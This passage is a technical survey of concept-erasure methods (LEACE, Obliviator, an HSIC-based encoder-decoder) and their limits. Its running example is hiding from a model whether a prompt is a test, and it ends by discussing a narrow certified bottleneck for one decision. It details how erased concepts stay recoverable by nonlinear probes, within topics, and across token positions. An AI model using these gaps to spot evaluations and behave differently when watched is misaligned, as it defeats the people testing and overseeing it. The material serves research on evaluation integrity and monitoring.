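$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]).$$

The matrix $W$ whitens the activations, $P$ keeps only the directions in which the whitened activations correlate with the label, and $W^{+}$ reverses the whitening. Subtracting the result removes that correlation. For a yes-or-no label there is only one such direction. If $u = \mu_1 - \mu_0$ is the difference between the average activations for yes and no, and $S^+$ is the inverse of the covariance matrix (or its pseudoinverse), the formula becomes

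$$r(x) = x - \frac{u^\top S^{+}(x-\mathbb{E}[X])}{u^\top S^{+}u}\;u.$$

After this edit the two averages are equal, which is exactly the condition for linear guardedness. Of all the edits of this linear form that equalise the averages, this one changes the activations least in mean squared distance. When *LEACE* removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

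The guarantee covers only linear predictors, and strictly holds only on the data used to fit the edit. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, tested it on photographs of faces, with four image models and 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. After LEACE had erased an attribute, a linear probe on the fitting data had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new photographs, linear probes averaged 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the image model, but small neural networks averaged 0.86 to 0.90, recovering almost everything the edit had hidden from linear probes.

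*LEACE* conjectures that no feasible edit to the activations can stop every nonlinear probe from recovering a concept without also destroying other information, unless the editor knows in detail how the data are generated. One reason is that the activations could contain the concept in encrypted form.

### What perfect erasure would cost

In principle, perfect erasure is cheap. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves that if an edited activation $Z$ contains no information about the concept $Y$, then

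$$I(Z;X) = I(Z;X \mid Y) \le H(X \mid Y).$$

If the activation determines a balanced yes-or-no concept, $H(X \mid Y)$ is one bit less than $H(X)$, so an ideal edit would remove exactly one bit.

Reaching this limit takes strong assumptions. The paper requires finitely many possible activations with known probabilities, and the "yes" and "no" activations must have the same list of probabilities, in any order. The edit pairs each "yes" activation with an equally likely "no" activation and gives both the same output. Suppose four prompts are equally likely. An algebra problem and a question about capital cities are tests, while a letter to a landlord and a cake recipe are ordinary. Merging the algebra problem with the letter, and the capitals question with the recipe, hides which prompts are tests and keeps one of the two original bits of information.

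But a model that sees only the merged output has to treat the algebra problem and the letter the same way. The formula measures how many bits survive, not whether they are useful. When all the probabilities are equal, any pairing reaches the limit. When the probabilities don't match, erasure can still be perfect but loses more information. On real embeddings, *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* has to estimate the probabilities from samples, so its guarantee depends on the accuracy of those estimates.

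### Training an eraser against nonlinear readers

Other methods train a neural network to do the editing. One is Obliviator, introduced in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026). It edits the activations in several rounds, each time reducing their dependence on the unwanted concept, as measured by a kernel measure called HSIC, while trying to preserve other information. Like distance correlation, HSIC is zero only if two variables are independent, for suitable kernels. On three text datasets, the best earlier methods left nonlinear probes 8 to 14 percentage points above chance, whereas Obliviator brought them close to chance.

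That evidence comes from trained probes, so it is no stronger than the probes. Akbari and colleagues also explain that estimating the dependence from finite samples requires assuming that it is smooth, and this assumption excludes lookup tables.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, October 2026) presents a simpler method. An encoder turns the activation into a code, and a decoder tries to rebuild the activation from the code and the concept label. Training penalises reconstruction error and dependence between the code and the label, measured by HSIC. Because the decoder is given the label, the code doesn't need to contain it. The paper proves that if reconstruction is perfect and the code is fully independent of the label, the code keeps as much information about the activation as any representation without the concept can. The full theory also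 assumes that everything else in the activation is independent of the concept.

Training does not reach these ideal conditions, as Simai and colleagues acknowledge. After the edit, probes recovered gender from BERT's representations of biographies with about 56% accuracy, compared with 53.7% from always guessing the more common gender. Accuracy at predicting profession fell from about 80% to about 74%. With Obliviator, at the same level of gender leakage, profession accuracy was only 56%, or 61% when its training used the profession labels.

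A direct test for dependence shows that some of the concept remains. On two datasets of tweets, Simai and colleagues erased the writer's race, which the datasets infer from dialect. They then compared HSIC on held-out tweets with its values after shuffling the labels. The table gives the number of samples, out of 20, in which the test detected dependence at the 5% level:

| Tweets per sample | First dataset | Second dataset |
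|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 4 |
| 5,000 | 13 | 10 |

A developer with 1,000 tweets per sample would have had forty null results in a row even though the concept was still present. The result also depended on the probe. On the first dataset, where guessing gives 50.1% accuracy, a four-layer network recovered race with 52.9% accuracy and a nearest-neighbour classifier with 57.3%.

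### Leaks within a topic

Erasing a concept across all inputs can leave it readable within each kind of input. Suppose again that 80% of tests are about mathematics but only 20% of ordinary prompts are. Let $m_1$ be the average activation for mathematics and $m_0$ the average for other topics, and suppose that within each topic these averages are the same for tests and ordinary prompts. The overall averages for tests and ordinary prompts then differ by

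$$(0.8\,m_1 + 0.2\,m_0) - (0.2\,m_1 + 0.8\,m_0) = 0.6\,(m_1 - m_0).$$

LEACE forces this difference to zero. This requires either that $m_1$ equals $m_0$, in which case a linear probe can no longer read the topic, or that the averages for tests and ordinary prompts differ within at least one topic, in which case a linear probe can read the test label there. He and colleagues prove that this conflict arises whenever the concept and the task are associated.

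The demonstration used chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for one. The diagnosis alone identifies tubes with an AUROC of 0.886. After LEACE, the best attack on the edited representations reached 0.804. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the attack still had an AUROC of 0.771, so the representations revealed information about tubes beyond the diagnosis. Comparing only the first two numbers might suggest otherwise.

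The edit also made collapsed lungs harder to detect. A linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.907 to 0.731, though a small neural network's fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. He and colleagues also tried a version of LEACE that equalises the averages within each diagnosis instead. The linear probe's AUROC recovered to 0.865, and leakage within diagnoses stayed about the same, at 0.767. These experiments used image models, but the proof applies to any activations.

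Even perfect erasure would not remove leaks within a topic. He and colleagues give the example of an edited representation that is the exclusive-or of the task label and the concept. This representation is independent of the concept, but anyone who also knows the task label can recover the concept from it. Later layers of a language model could get the task label from another token position that the developer did not edit.

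### Could a language model still work?

Even linear edits to activations can seriously damage a model when applied at every layer. *LEACE* removed part of speech from the input to each layer of several language models and measured their loss at predicting text, in bits per byte. The loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and from 0.62 to 3.20 for Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model. The Pythia result is worse than the 2.66 of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. Removing random directions instead had little effect. Part of speech matters to almost every word, so removing a narrower concept might do much less damage, but the paper leaves that to future work.

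Simai and colleagues came closest to running a language model through a bottleneck. At every step of generation, they replaced the final-layer activation of Qwen2.5-7B with one their decoder rebuilt from a code of 512 numbers, with the concept always set to "non-toxic". They then scored the generated text with the unmodified model. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has for the next token, rose from 3.44 to 2,807, so the text was unusable. Rebuilding the activations without changing the concept did the same damage, which points to rebuilding errors as the cause. A code of 2,048 numbers, trained on more positions, lowered perplexity to 10.9.

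Even the 512-number bottleneck did not remove the concept. New probes distinguished toxic from non-toxic prompts with 77.1% accuracy in the rebuilt activations, compared with 86.8% in the originals. Chance accuracy is 50%, and the topic alone gives 71.4%. Simai and colleagues got fluent text by adding only the decoder's change to the original activation, but that version also passes the original activation through, so it could not support a claim of absence.

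None of these experiments used a certified bottleneck, which would have to be far narrower than theirs. A single choice among 64 cells conveys at most 6 bits about the prompt, so the model could respond to all possible prompts in at most 64 ways, apart from random variation. That may be enough for a component that approves or rejects requests or picks a tool from a short menu, but it is not enough for a conversation.

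Passing on one cell number per token would convey much more, but a 1,000-token prompt would then have $64^{1{,}000}$ possible combinations of cells. Combinations would rarely repeat, so the developer would again have no useful upper bound for all the positions together. Certifying each position separately would not help, because a concept can be absent from each position alone but present in their combination.

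Many useful models also need information that reveals the concept. In the mathematics example, anything that reveals the topic can be used to identify tests with a balanced accuracy of at least 80%, so no method could correctly certify a figure of 53%.

The most plausible use is therefore a small component that makes one consequential decision and receives no information about the prompt except the cell number. None of these six works tests such a design inside a language model, so they don't show how accurate its decisions would be or how low a ceiling it could reach. The developer would also have to show that no other path carries information from the prompt to the decision. That requires examining how the system's components are connected, because measurements on the cells can't rule out other paths.
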